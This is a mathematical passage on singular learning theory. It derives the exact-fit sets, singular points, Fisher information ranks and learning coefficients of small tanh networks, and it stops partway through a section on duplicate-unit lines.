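The zeros of a smooth function that is not analytic can be more complicated. Let g(a, b) = e^(−1/a²) sin(1/a) for a ≠ 0 and g = 0 for a = 0. All derivatives of g exist and equal zero on the line a = 0, so its power series there is zero although the function is not. Its zeros are the line a = 0 and the lines a = 1/(nπ) for every nonzero integer n. Infinitely many of these lines pass through any disc around the origin, so no finite union of connected manifolds describes the set there. Any closed set, including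 a fractal, is the set of zeros of some smooth function. Analyticity guarantees that a catalogue of branches and crossings can describe W0 near any point.

### The rank of the Fisher information matrix

The Fisher information matrix combines the equations f(x) = t(x), one for every input, in a single gradient test. Its rank is the number of independent gradients among the outputs at all inputs, so it takes the place of the Jacobian's rank.

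For the tanh unit, the matrix has one nonzero entry at every point of the lines a = 0 and b = 0 except the origin. This entry is 1 − tanh(b)/b on a = 0 (0.668 at b = 3) and a²/3 on b = 0 (3 at a = 3). The rank is therefore 1, and the direction that the matrix sends to zero runs along the line. At the origin every entry is 0, so the rank is 0.

If the matrix has rank r at an exact fit with d weights, then some r inputs have independent output gradients. By the implicit function theorem, W0 lies inside a smooth manifold of dimension d − r near that point. If W0 also contains a branch of dimension d − r through the point, the branch fills the manifold there, so the point is smooth. This is how the rank shows that points on both lines are smooth, and a computer can run the same check on a sample of inputs.

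A lower rank does not settle whether the point is smooth or singular. The one-weight model f(x) = a²x, fitted to zero, has the single exact fit a = 0. This is an isolated point and so smooth, but the derivative 2ax vanishes there and the rank is 0. The rank also does not count how many parameters matter near a crossing. *DSLT 1* gives an example of a loss whose second derivatives all vanish at its crossing, like those of the tanh unit's loss. Judging by the rank, no parameter would matter there.

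The tanh unit is therefore singular as a model at every point of the cross, while the origin is the only singular point of W0. The models met so far show how these two senses of "singular" come apart:

| Model and target | W0 | Singular points of W0 | Fisher rank on W0 (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u + vx, any line | one point | none | 2 |
| abx, target x | hyperbola ab = 1 | none | 1 |
| abx, target 0 | cross | the origin | 1, but 0 at the origin |
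| a tanh(bx), target tanh(x) | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | none | 2 |
| a tanh(bx), target 0 | cross | the origin | 1, but 0 at the origin |

If the Fisher information matrix is positive definite at a point of W0, then K has a strict local minimum there, so the point is isolated in W0 and therefore smooth. It follows that the matrix is degenerate at every singular point of W0. The converse is false, because the matrix is also degenerate at every point of the hyperbola, which is smooth.

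The table's last two rows are for the same tanh unit. For the target tanh(x), matching the slope at zero requires ab = 1 and matching the cubic term requires ab³ = 1, which leaves only the two isolated fits. The model is singular, but this target has no singular weights, so the shape of W0 depends on the target as well as on the network.

### Singular points among the functions

The word "singular" is also used for points in the set of functions that a network can compute, which is a different space from the space of its weights. Each function is one point in this set, however many weight settings compute it, so all of W0 shrinks to a single point, the target. That point may be singular in the set of functions even when a given weight setting is a smooth point of W0, and the reverse can also happen. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*,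 study the tanh unit in both spaces. In weight space, the weights that fit zero form what they call the critical set. In the set of functions, the critical set becomes one point, and for a single input, the functions with ab > 0 and those with ab < 0 form two sheets that touch only at that point.

The zero function is singular for a different reason than the point where the lines cross. With b fixed, raising a from 0 to a small value s changes the output from zero to s tanh(bx), so the function moves in the direction tanh(bx). Different values of b give different directions, and tanh(x), tanh(2x), tanh(3x) and so on are linearly independent. The tangent directions at the zero function therefore span infinitely many dimensions, whereas a set of functions with two weights has only a plane of tangent directions at a smooth point. Weights such as a = 0, b = 3 compute this singular function even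 though they are smooth points of W0.

For a network with two inputs, Amari and colleagues fix the length of the incoming weight vector at 1, so that only its angle varies, and add a fixed bias. The outgoing weight then acts as the distance from the tip of a cone, and the angle as the position around it. When the outgoing weight is zero, every angle gives the zero function, which is the tip. Following earlier work by Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat, they replace the tangent space at points like the tip with a tangent cone. The cusp also appears in a statistical model that mixes two bell curves in fixed, unequal proportions with a fixed overall mean. When the distance u between the peaks is small, two of the coordinates that describe the mixture are proportional to u² and u³.

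W0 can be singular even when the set of functions is smooth. The functions abx, for example, are the straight lines cx through the origin, which form a smooth one-dimensional set, but W0 for the zero target is a cross. Conversely, a curve of functions can cross itself without any degenerate weights. Let one weight t determine f(x) = (t² − 1) + t(t² − 1)x, which traces the nodal cubic in the plane of intercepts and slopes. The curve crosses itself at the zero function, for which W0 is the two isolated points t = 1 and t = −1. The Fisher information is 4 + 4/3 ≈ 5.3 at both points, so neither is degenerate.

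Shahverdi and colleagues, who study networks with polynomial activations, call the singularities of singular learning theory and those of the function set "different and incomparable". Their convolutional networks, which slide one small set of weights along the input, behave like the nodal cubic. Apart from the zero function, the Jacobian has full rank at every weight setting, and singular functions arise only where separate weight settings compute the same function. In their fully connected networks, singular functions arise from inactive units, as with tanh. If a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can vary without changing the function. Together, these weight settings give more independent directions in which the function can change than the function set has dimensions. The proof requires an activation with enough nonzero coefficients and some conditions on the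 layer widths.

One small case has been worked out completely. The network has two inputs, two hidden units without biases, one output, six weights and the activation z³ + z². Each function it computes is a polynomial with seven coefficients. Together with their limit points, these functions form a six-dimensional surface in the space of coefficients. Computer algebra shows that the singular points of this surface form a three-dimensional set. They are exactly the functions the network computes when one outgoing weight is zero or both hidden units have the same incoming weights, so a network with one hidden unit could also compute them. For fully connected networks in general, it remains open whether every singular function comes from a smaller network in this way. The extension to activations like tanh relies on an approximation argument that has been sketched but not proved.

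## Solving for the weights that let two tanh units copy a one-unit target

A single tanh unit fits the zero target along two crossing lines. When a network has two tanh units and the target is tanh(x), one unit is enough to produce the target, and the other is spare. The exact fits are the weights for which

a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x) = tanh(x) for every x in [−1, 1]

A weight setting is now a list of four numbers, (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂). Some solutions are easy to guess. At (1, 1, 0, 5) the second unit's outgoing weight is zero, at (1, 1, 7, 0) its incoming weight is zero, and at (½, 1, ½, 1) the two units are identical and each supplies half of the target. To show that these are the only kinds of solution, we need one fact about tanh curves.

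### Tanh curves with different slopes cannot cancel

Let β₁, …, βₙ be different positive numbers, and suppose that

c₁ tanh(β₁x) + … + cₙ tanh(βₙx) = 0 for every x in [−1, 1]

Then every coefficient c is zero, so the curves are linearly independent. The rule covers only positive β because tanh(−βx) is −tanh(βx) and the curve for β = 0 is zero.

The proof uses complex inputs. The sum equals its power series near x = 0, and since the sum is zero there, so is every coefficient of the series. The series is therefore also zero when x is a small complex number. Put x = iy, where i² = −1 and y is real. Because tanh(iy) = i tan(y), the equation becomes

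c₁ tan(β₁y) + … + cₙ tan(βₙy) = 0

for small y. Both sides are analytic in y, so the equation continues to hold as y grows, until one of the tangents becomes infinite. The function tan(βy) first does so at y = π/(2β), so the term with the largest β gets there before the others. If its coefficient were not zero, the term would grow without limit while all the other terms stayed finite, and the sum could not remain zero. Its coefficient is therefore zero. Deleting that term and repeating the argument removes the rest one at a time.

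A point where a function becomes infinite in this way is called a pole. The poles of tanh(βx) nearest to zero are ±iπ/(2β). The point x = iy with y = π/6 ≈ 0.52 distinguishes tanh(x) from tanh(3x), because tan(3y) is infinite there and tan(y) is 0.58. The next pole of tanh(3x), at iπ/2, would not distinguish them, because tanh(x) has a pole there too.

### The twelve lines

To apply the rule, we move tanh(x) to the left-hand side and group the terms by the size of their incoming weight. The curves with incoming weight ±1 must add up to tanh(x), and those with incoming weights of any other given size must add up to zero.

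If neither b₁ nor b₂ is ±1, nothing cancels the target, so this case has no solutions.

Suppose b₁ is ±1 and b₂ is not. The first unit must then produce the whole target, so (a₁, b₁) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The second unit must output zero, which requires a₂ = 0 or b₂ = 0, as for a single unit. Swapping the units gives the solutions where b₂ is ±1 and b₁ is not.

In the last case, both incoming weights are ±1. Each unit then outputs aᵢbᵢ tanh(x), and the only remaining condition is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1. Each of the four sign choices gives a line of solutions.

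W0 is therefore a union of 12 straight lines in four-dimensional space. In the table, t is any real number:

| Line | Branch | (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | zero-output | (1, 1, 0, t) |
| O2 | zero-output | (0, t, 1, 1) |
| O3 | zero-output | (−1, −1, 0, t) |
| O4 | zero-output | (0, t, −1, −1) |
| I1 | zero-input | (1, 1, t, 0) |
| I2 | zero-input | (t, 0, 1, 1) |
| I3 | zero-input | (−1, −1, t, 0) |
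| I4 | zero-input | (t, 0, −1, −1) |
| D1 | duplicate-unit | (t, 1, 1 − t, 1) |
| D2 | duplicate-unit | (t, −1, 1 + t, 1) |
| D3 | duplicate-unit | (t, −1, −1 − t, −1) |
| D4 | duplicate-unit | (t, 1, t − 1, −1) |

On D1, for example, t = 3 gives 3 tanh(x) − 2 tanh(x), and on D4 it gives 3 tanh(x) + 2 tanh(−x). Both equal tanh(x). The duplicate-unit lines therefore include fits in which each unit's output is much larger than the target and the two outputs mostly cancel.

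The power series provides an independent check that needs no complex numbers. Matching the coefficients of x, x³ and x⁵ gives

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1, a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³ = 1, a₁b₁⁵ + a₂b₂⁵ = 1

The left-hand sides are the sums P₁, P₃ and P₅ from the zero target, and setting all three to 1 in the relation that links them gives

(1 − b₁²)(1 − b₂²) = 0

So at least one incoming weight is ±1. If b₁ = ±1, subtracting the first equation from the second gives a₂b₂(b₂² − 1) = 0. Then a₂ = 0, b₂ = 0 or b₂ = ±1, which again gives the three kinds of line.

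All three equations are necessary, whereas two were enough for the zero target. The weights (0.8, 2, −0.2, 3) satisfy the first two, but the left-hand side of the third is −23 instead of 1.

### Sussmann's theorem

In 1992, Héctor Sussmann proved the general result behind this calculation for networks with biases and one hidden layer of tanh units. Farrugia-Roberts, in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, states it in terms of reducible weights. A weight setting is reducible if some hidden unit has an incoming or outgoing weight of zero, or if two units have the same incoming weight and bias up to a common sign. Sussmann showed that these are exactly the settings whose function a network with fewer hidden units could compute. He also showed that two irreducible settings compute the same function only if swapping and flipping units turns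 one into the other. Flipping a unit reverses the signs of its incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight together, which leaves its contribution to the network's output unchanged because tanh is odd.

The 12 lines follow almost directly from the theorem. One unit can compute tanh(x), so every exact fit with two units must be reducible, meaning that it has a zero outgoing weight, a zero incoming weight, or b₁ = ±b₂. Removing or merging the redundant unit leaves one unit that computes tanh(x), and its weights must be (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

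The target tanh(x) + tanh(2x) needs both units, and its W0 consists of only eight isolated points, given by two ways to order the units times four ways to choose their signs. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) proves the stronger result that if a sequence of networks converges to a function that needs all of their units, the weights in the sequence stay bounded. For the target tanh(x), the weights can grow without bound, because each of the 12 lines extends to infinity and every point on it is an exact fit.

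With biases, the nearest pole is no longer enough to prove independence. The poles of tanh(βx + γ) lie on the vertical line Re x = −γ/β in the complex plane, so units with different biases can have their poles on different lines. Bioli and colleagues, who credit the technique to Charles Fefferman, take a unit with the largest β and show that infinitely many of its poles belong to no other unit. Their version also allows the coefficients to be polynomials in x. In a sum that equals zero, that unit's coefficient must vanish at infinitely many points, so it must be the zero polynomial.

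Sussmann assumed that the two networks agree at every real input, which for tanh units follows from agreement on [−1, 1]. Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, show that a finite sample is enough. If a network has P weights, then for almost every choice of 2P + 1 inputs, any two weight settings that give the same outputs at those inputs compute the same function. A network with two hidden units and biases has seven weights, so almost any 15 inputs suffice, provided the outputs are observed exactly.

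The short list of redundancies depends on the activation. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, trace the different ways to write a function with one hidden layer to "zero networks", which output zero at every input although none of their units does so alone. The oddness of tanh supplies one of these, tanh(x) + tanh(−x) = 0. A clipped ReLU, which equals x between 0 and 1 and is constant outside that range, has another. Writing it as r(x), we have

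r(x) = ½r(2x) + ½r(2x − 1)

Two units with different biases can therefore copy a single unit, even though neither is silent and neither duplicates the other. Each unit on the right can in turn be replaced by two more, and this can be repeated indefinitely. For this activation, a list of exact fits that covered only silent and duplicate units would be incomplete. Sussmann's theorem rules out these additional fits for tanh.

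### Three ways to add a spare unit

The three kinds of line also correspond to three ways of adding a hidden unit to a network without changing its function. Fukumizu and Amari catalogued these methods. Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues extended the catalogue to deeper networks and to several added units in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (2019), where they call the methods inactive propagation (the zero-output branch), inactive units (the zero-input branch) and unit replication (the duplicate-unit branch).

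Their formulas give the number of free weights that each method creates when one unit is added between a layer of D units and a layer of M units. Inactive propagation leaves the D incoming weights free, and inactive units leave the M outgoing weights free. Replication also leaves M weights free, because the copies can share the original outgoing weights in any proportion. In the present network D and M are both 1, so every branch is a line. With ten inputs, the inactive-propagation branches would have ten dimensions and the others would still be lines. They add that, by Sussmann's theorem, the three methods essentially cover all the possibilities for tanh networks with one hidden layer.

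The methods differ when the smaller network does not fit the target exactly. Fukumizu and Amari proved that a critical point of the smaller network, where all derivatives of the loss are zero, always gives whole lines of critical points in the network with one more unit. Replication produces such lines, but Fukumizu and colleagues note that the other two methods do not in general preserve critical points, even though they preserve the function. This makes no difference on W0, where every point fits the target exactly and so minimizes the loss.

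### Where the lines cross

Each zero-output line meets three other lines, and there are no further crossings:

| Line | Crossing with a zero-input line | Crossings with duplicate-unit lines |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | (1, 1, 0, 0), with I1 | (1, 1, 0, 1), with D1; (1, 1, 0, −1), with D4 |
| O2 | (0, 0, 1, 1), with I2 | (0, 1, 1, 1), with D1; (0, −1, 1, 1), with D2 |
| O3 | (−1, −1, 0, 0), with I3 | (−1, −1, 0, 1), with D2; (−1, −1, 0, −1), with D3 |
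| O4 | (0, 0, −1, −1), with I4 | (0, −1, −1, −1), with D3; (0, 1, −1, −1), with D4 |

We can see why by moving along O1, where the first unit produces the whole output, the second unit's outgoing weight is 0, and its incoming weight varies. When that incoming weight reaches 0, the second unit contributes nothing even if its outgoing weight is nonzero, so I1 begins there. When it reaches 1 or −1, the second unit computes the same curve as the first, up to sign, so the two units can start to share the output.

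No other pair of lines meets, because the two lines in each pair have different values for some fixed weight. A zero-input line has an incoming weight of 0, while both incoming weights are ±1 on a duplicate-unit line. Different duplicate-unit lines differ in the sign of an incoming weight, and O1 and O2 differ in a₁, which is 1 on one and 0 on the other. That leaves 12 crossings, with exactly two lines meeting at each. At four of them the spare unit has both weights zero, and at the other eight a silent unit is a copy of the useful one.

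Swapping the units and flipping their signs gives eight symmetries of weight space, including the identity. They preserve distances and the network's output, so they map W0 to itself. For any two of the four crossings of the first type, some symmetry takes one to the other. The same holds for the eight crossings of the second type, so testing one crossing of each type is enough.

Near (1, 1, 0, 0), every exact fit has a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂b₂ = 0, so the exact fits form a cross in the plane of a₂ and b₂. The first unit already fits tanh(x), which leaves the second to fit the zero target, and a single unit with that target gives the same cross. Removing the point (1, 1, 0, 0) splits the cross into four pieces, so the point is singular.

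At (1, 1, 0, 1), where O1 and D1 cross, removing the point again leaves four pieces. The tangent directions, (0, 0, 0, 1) along O1 and (1, 0, −1, 0) along D1, are perpendicular. Their sum is not a tangent direction. A step of 0.1 along the sum gives (1.1, 1, −0.1, 1.1), where the output at x = 1 is 0.7577 and the target is 0.7616. The gradient test also shows that the set is not a smooth curve at this point, because functions that vanish on both lines have at most two independent gradients there, and a smooth curve in four dimensions needs three.

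### The Fisher rank on the lines

Grohs and Trödler prove that the derivatives of a tanh network's output with respect to its weights are linearly independent exactly when the network has none of the redundancies in Sussmann's list. Their result also covers networks with several hidden layers. Every point of W0 has such a redundancy, so the Fisher information matrix is degenerate on all 12 lines, though its rank varies from line to line.

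At a point of O1 with b₂ = 2, the derivatives with respect to a₁, b₁ and a₂ are tanh(x), x/cosh²(x) and tanh(2x), and the derivative with respect to b₂ is zero. The first three are linearly independent by the result of Bioli and colleagues, so the rank is 3. On I1, away from the crossing, the derivative with respect to b₂ is a nonzero multiple of x and the derivative with respect to a₂ is zero, so the rank is again 3. In both cases, the only direction in which the output doesn't change to first order is along the line itself.

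On D1 both units compute the same curve, and the four derivatives are

tanh(x), t · x/cosh²(x), tanh(x), (1 − t) · x/cosh²(x)

The derivatives of the output with respect to the four weights contain only two independent functions, so the matrix has rank 2 along the whole line, including its crossings. The matrix sends two directions to zero. One runs along D1 and shifts outgoing weight from one unit to the other. The other, (0, 1 − t, 0, −t), moves the two incoming weights apart in proportions that cancel the change in output to first order. At t = ½, moving the incoming weights to 1.05 and 0.95 changes the output at x = 1 by only 0.0008. This small change is not zero, because W0 contains only the line D1 near that point.

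Away from its two crossings, D1 therefore consists of smooth points, though the rank there is too low to prove it. The rank is also 2 at the crossing (1, 1, 0, 1), so it cannot distinguish the crossing from nearby points on D1. At this crossing t is 1, and the second direction becomes (0, 0, 0, −1), the direction of O1. Moving in this direction keeps the fit exact, whereas at the smooth points of D1 moving in the second direction preserves the fit only to first order.

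### One loop, and the longest way around it

The table of crossings also shows how the set hangs together. Starting on O1 and moving from line to line, one can go through

O1, D1, O2, D2, O3, D3, O4, D4

and back to O1. The parts of these lines between the crossings form a closed loop with eight corners. Its sides on the zero-output lines have length 2 and those on the duplicate-unit lines have length √2, so the loop is about 13.7 long. Each zero-input line is attached at the middle of a side of length 2. All 12 lines also continue to infinity in both directions, but W0 is in one piece.

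Half a turn around the loop, from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (−1, −1, 0, 0), flips the signs of both of the first unit's weights. In a network with one unit, the fits (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are isolated from each other, and only adding the second unit connects them. After a quarter turn, from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 1), the second unit, rather than the first, copies the target.

Farrugia-Roberts proves the general theorem for tanh networks with one hidden layer and biases. If a weight setting is reducible, a path of finitely many straight segments connects it to every other setting that computes the same function, and the function stays the same along the path. The proof moves a working unit's weights into a blank unit, one whose weights are all zero. First the blank unit's incoming weight and bias are changed to match the working unit's, then the outgoing weight is transferred to the blank unit, and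 finally the old unit's incoming weight and bias go to zero. On W0, this is the quarter turn along O1, D1 and O2. An irreducible network has no blank unit, and its equivalent settings are isolated points.

How many segments a path needs depends on where it begins and ends. The worst case here starts on one zero-input line and ends on the one attached to the opposite side of the loop, for example from (1, 1, 3, 0) to (−1, −1, 3, 0):

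| Segment | Line | Ends at | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | the spare unit's outgoing weight goes to zero |
| 2 | O1 | (1, 1, 0, 1) | its incoming weight goes to 1 |
| 3 | D1 | (0, 1, 1, 1) | the outgoing weight moves to the second unit |
| 4 | O2 | (0, −1, 1, 1) | the first unit's incoming weight changes sign |
| 5 | D2 | (−1, −1, 0, 1) | the work returns to the first unit |
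| 6 | O3 | (−1, −1, 0, 0) | the second unit's incoming weight goes to zero |
| 7 | I3 | (−1, −1, 3, 0) | its outgoing weight grows back to 3 |

No path between these points has fewer than seven segments. Since W0 consists of finitely many lines, each straight segment in it stays on one line. The path must leave I1 along O1 and reach I3 along O3, and both routes around the loop from O1 to O3 pass through three more lines. Every other pair of points can be joined with at most seven segments, so seven is the maximum.

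The path is about 12.8 long, but its ends are only 2.8 apart. The straight line between its ends leaves W0 and passes through (0, 0, 3, 0), where the network outputs zero and the loss is 0.119.

Farrugia-Roberts gives the same number as an upper bound: at most seven segments connect any two equivalent settings if the function needs no more than half of the hidden units. A network with two units that needs only one just meets this condition. His construction alternates between changing outgoing and incoming weights, in the same order as the table. If all biases are zero at both ends, they stay at zero along the whole path, so the bound also covers the network without biases. The bound no longer applies with fewer spare units. For example, if three units compute a function that needs two, the single blank unit must serve as temporary storage, and exchanging the other two takes three manoeuvres.

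The loop exists because tanh is odd. For an activation that is zero at zero but has no sign symmetry or other zero networks, only O1, O2, I1, I2 and D1 would remain. They would form a chain in the order I1, O1, D1, O2, I2, and the longest route along it would have five segments. Farrugia-Roberts notes that Şimşek and colleagues had already constructed similar paths in 2021 for networks without the sign flip.

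### Adding biases

With a hidden bias cᵢ in each unit and an output bias d, the network has seven weights, and the equation becomes

a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + a₂ tanh(b₂x + c₂) + d = tanh(x)

The cases are the same as before, with the pair (b, c) in place of b, and the independence result with biases settles them. A unit that produces the whole target has (a, b, c) equal to (1, 1, 0) or (−1, −1, 0). If a, b and c without subscripts are the weights of the spare unit, the branches are:

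| Branch | Conditions | Free weights | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero-output | a = 0, d = 0 | b, c | 2 |
| zero-input | b = 0, d = −a tanh(c) | a, c | 2 |
| duplicate-unit | each (bᵢ, cᵢ) is (1, 0) or (−1, 0); a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1; d = 0 | one outgoing weight | 1 |

There are still four branches of each kind. The zero-input lines have become curved sheets, for the same reason as with a single unit. Without an output bias they stay lines, and the dimensions are 2, 1 and 1. The duplicate-unit branches are lines with or without an output bias. Two units can jointly produce the target only if both the incoming weight and the bias match, so the bias cannot vary.

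A zero-output sheet and a zero-input sheet now meet along a line on which only the spare unit's bias varies, as they do for a single unit with both biases. A duplicate-unit line meets a zero-output sheet at a single point, where the spare unit's incoming weight and bias are (1, 0) or (−1, 0). Removing that point leaves three pieces, the punctured sheet and two half-lines. The point is singular because a smooth curve would split into two pieces and a smooth surface would stay in one.

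The Fisher rank behaves as it did without biases. It is 5 out of 7 at typical points of the sheets, which matches their dimension of 2. On the duplicate-unit lines it is 4, which would allow up to three dimensions, but the lines have only one.

Since the branches touch in the same pattern as before, the longest route still has to pass through seven of them. The conditions defining each branch are analytic, so if they hold on part of a straight segment, they hold on all of it, and the segment cannot switch branches partway. Farrugia-Roberts's bound of seven is therefore exact for two tanh units and a target that needs one.

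## Measuring how much of weight space lies close to each part of the set

W0 has zero volume, but we can compare its parts by measuring the volume of nearby weights whose loss is below a small tolerance. This volume shrinks to zero as the tolerance does, at a rate that depends on the part of the set.

### The exponent λ and the multiplicity m

Choose an exact fit, put a small ball around it, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss K is below ε. If the loss is analytic, then for small ε

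V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m − 1)

where c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a whole number, at least 1. *The Local Learning Coefficient* calls λ the local learning coefficient and m the local multiplicity. The smaller λ is, the more weights fit almost exactly. When m = 1, halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so it takes λ extra bits of information to locate weights with half the loss.

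For the straight-line model, the weights with K below ε fill an ellipse with half-axes √(2ε) and √(6ε), whose area is about 10.9ε. So λ = 1 and m = 1. In general, a regular model with d weights has a bowl-shaped loss, so the volume of weights with K below ε is proportional to ε^(d/2), and λ = d/2.

For the single tanh unit with the zero target, K is about 0.334a² near the point a = 0, b = 3. There, the weights with K below ε form a strip that extends about 1.73√ε to each side of the line a = 0. The strip's area is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. K stays at zero along the line, so that direction adds nothing to λ.

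*Bayesian Generalization Error of Poisson Mixture and Simplex Vandermonde Matrix Type Singularity* (Sato and Watanabe, 2019) lists rules that make λ easier to compute. Replacing the loss with any function that stays between two positive multiples of it leaves λ unchanged. If the loss is a sum of two terms that depend on separate weights, their values of λ add up. If it is a product of two such terms, λ is the smaller of the two values. A smooth change of coordinates also preserves λ and m, because it multiplies small volumes by factors that stay between two positive constants.

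### The area around the cross

In the square where a and b both lie between −1 and 1, the tanh unit's loss is between 0.119a²b² and 0.167a²b². To estimate how much of the square has loss below ε, we therefore need the area where |ab| is below some δ proportional to √ε.

Take the quarter of the square where a and b are positive. For a below δ, every b is allowed, which gives an area of δ. For a between δ and 1, b can go up to δ/a, and integrating δ/a from δ to 1 gives δ ln(1/δ). The four quarters together have the area

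4δ(1 + ln(1/δ))

For δ = 0.01 this is 0.224, or 5.6% of the square. The strip |a| < 0.01 alone has an area of 0.04.

The logarithm arises because the strip around the line a = 0 gets wider towards the crossing. At height b it reaches δ/|b| to each side. The part of the strip between b = 0.1 and b = 1 is ten times as long and a tenth as wide as the part between b = 0.01 and b = 0.1, so the two have the same area. With a smaller δ, more of these equal-area parts fit before the strip is as wide as the square.

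Since δ is proportional to √ε, the area is proportional to √ε · ln(1/ε) for small ε. The exponent λ is ½ both at the crossing and elsewhere on the lines, but m is 2 at the crossing and 1 elsewhere, so only the crossing has the logarithmic factor. At a = 0, b = 0.01 the strip is very wide, so the constant c is large, but the area within a small enough ball around that point has no logarithmic factor because the ball does not contain the origin.

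With two inputs, the logarithm disappears. The unit a tanh(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) has a loss comparable to a²(b₁² + b₂²), so its W0 consists of the plane a = 0 and the line b₁ = b₂ = 0. The factor a² has λ = ½ and the factor b₁² + b₂² has λ = 1, so λ is ½ on the plane and 1 on the rest of the line. At the point where they meet, λ = ½ and m = 1. The region around the plane still widens as δ/|b|, but the integral of 1/|b| over a disc is finite because there is much less room near b = 0 in two dimensions than in one. With one input, both factors have λ = ½, and this tie produces the logarithm.

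### The same answer from a pole

Watanabe's theory defines λ and m through the zeta function, ζ(z), which is the integral of K^z over the weights, usually weighted by a prior. If we replace K with a²b² on the square and give all weights the same prior density, the integral splits into two identical factors:

ζ(z) = ∫₋₁¹ |a|^(2z) da · ∫₋₁¹ |b|^(2z) db = (2/(2z + 1))² = 4/(2z + 1)²

The formula is infinite at z = −½, so ζ has a pole there, of order 2 because the denominator is squared. By definition, −λ is the largest pole and m is its order, which again gives λ = ½ and m = 2. Near a point on one of the lines, only one of the weights comes close to zero, so only one factor has a pole, and its order is 1.

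The two methods agree because adding up the areas at each level of loss also gives ζ. The area where a²b² is below t is 4√t(1 + ½ ln(1/t)), which grows with t at the rate ln(1/t)/√t. Integrating t^z times this rate from 0 to 1 gives 1/(z + ½)², which is ζ(z).

For more complicated losses, Watanabe uses a change of coordinates that turns K into a product of powers. If a coordinate u appears in K as u^(2k), and the volume factor of the change contains u^h, its pole gives the value (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest of these values is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that reach it together. For a²b² the original coordinates already work, with h = 0 and k = 1 for both.

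For a polynomial in two weights, a drawing often gives λ directly. Each term becomes a point whose coordinates are its exponents, so a²b² becomes (2, 2). The drawing shades the smallest convex region that contains these points and everything above and to the right of them. If the diagonal from the origin enters this region at (s, s), then λ = 1/s, provided that the terms on the region's edges meet a condition that a single product of powers always meets. For a²b² this gives λ = ½. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) turns this older method into an algorithm that finishes for every polynomial in two weights, changing coordinates where the condition fails.

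### What λ and m do in Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference assigns a prior probability density to the weights before any data arrive. The evidence for a model is the probability it gives to the observed data, averaged over this prior. Suppose that n data points come from the target plus noise. A weight setting with loss K gives them a lower probability than an exact fit does, typically by a factor of about e^(−nK). Weights with K far above 1/n therefore contribute little, and the evidence is roughly the probability under an exact fit times the prior volume where K is below 1/n. Setting ε = 1/n in the volume law and taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's formula:

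−ln(evidence) = −ln(probability of the data under an exact fit) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + remainder

The remainder stays bounded in probability as n grows. The formula assumes a bounded region of weights and a prior that is positive on W0. Aoyagi proves that changing the prior does not affect λ or m as long as the prior remains positive at the fit.

For a regular model with d weights, the formula gives the penalty (d/2) ln n of the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing models. With n = 10,000, ln n is 9.2 and ln ln n is 2.2, so a regular model with two weights has a penalty of 9.2. For the tanh unit with the zero target, the penalty is 4.6 if the prior covers only a stretch of one line, and 2.4 if the prior also covers the crossing. These numbers leave out the remainder, which may be just as large. In the same theory, λ/n is the leading term in the average excess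 error of Bayesian predictions on new data, so a smaller λ also means better predictions.

### Two units: the zero-output and zero-input lines

With two tanh units and the target tanh(x), take a fit where the first unit copies the target, and let p = a₁ − 1 and q = b₁ − 1 near it. The error of the network is then exactly

f(x) − tanh(x) = p · T(x) + q · G(x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x)

where T(x) = tanh(b₁x) and G(x) = (tanh(b₁x) − tanh(x))/q, which tends to x/cosh²(x) as q goes to zero.

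Near (1, 1, 0, 2), on the zero-output line O1, the error is a sum of three functions close to tanh(x), x/cosh²(x) and tanh(2x), with coefficients p, q and a₂. These functions are linearly independent, so the matrix of their averaged products is positive definite, and K lies between two positive multiples of p² + q² + a₂². Aoyagi proves this comparison for polynomials, using the smallest and largest eigenvalues of such a matrix. Each square adds ½ to λ and the free weight b₂ adds nothing, so λ = 3/2.

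Near (1, 1, 2, 0), on the zero-input line I1, the last term of the error is b₂ times a function close to 2x. The loss is comparable to p² + q² + b₂², so λ is again 3/2.

At (1, 1, 0, 0), where these two lines cross, the last term is a₂b₂ times a function close to x. The loss is comparable to

p² + q² + a₂²b₂²

and λ = ½ + ½ + ½ = 3/2. To have K below ε, p and q must each stay within a multiple of √ε, and a₂ and b₂ must stay within the region around a cross, whose area is proportional to √ε · ln(1/ε). The total volume is proportional to ε^(3/2) · ln(1/ε), so m = 2. Just as for the single unit, crossing a zero-output line with a zero-input line adds a logarithm and leaves the exponent alone.

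These exponents hold only at very small losses, because the three functions are nearly linearly dependent on [−1, 1]. For example, 3 tanh(x) − x/cosh²(x) − 2x stays within 0.14 of zero there, and within 0.01 for |x| up to ½. Weight changes in these proportions raise the loss far more slowly than others of the same size, so the volume law with λ = 3/2 becomes accurate only when K is very small.

### Two units: the duplicate-unit lines

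On the duplicate-unit line D1, both units have incoming weight 1, and the outgoing weights add up to 1. New coordinates bring out the shape of the loss:

- p = a₁ + a₂ − 1, the error in the total outgoing weight
- q = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)/(a₁ + a₂) − 1, the error in the average incoming weight, with the outgoing weights as proportions
- h = b₂ − b₁, the gap between the incoming weights

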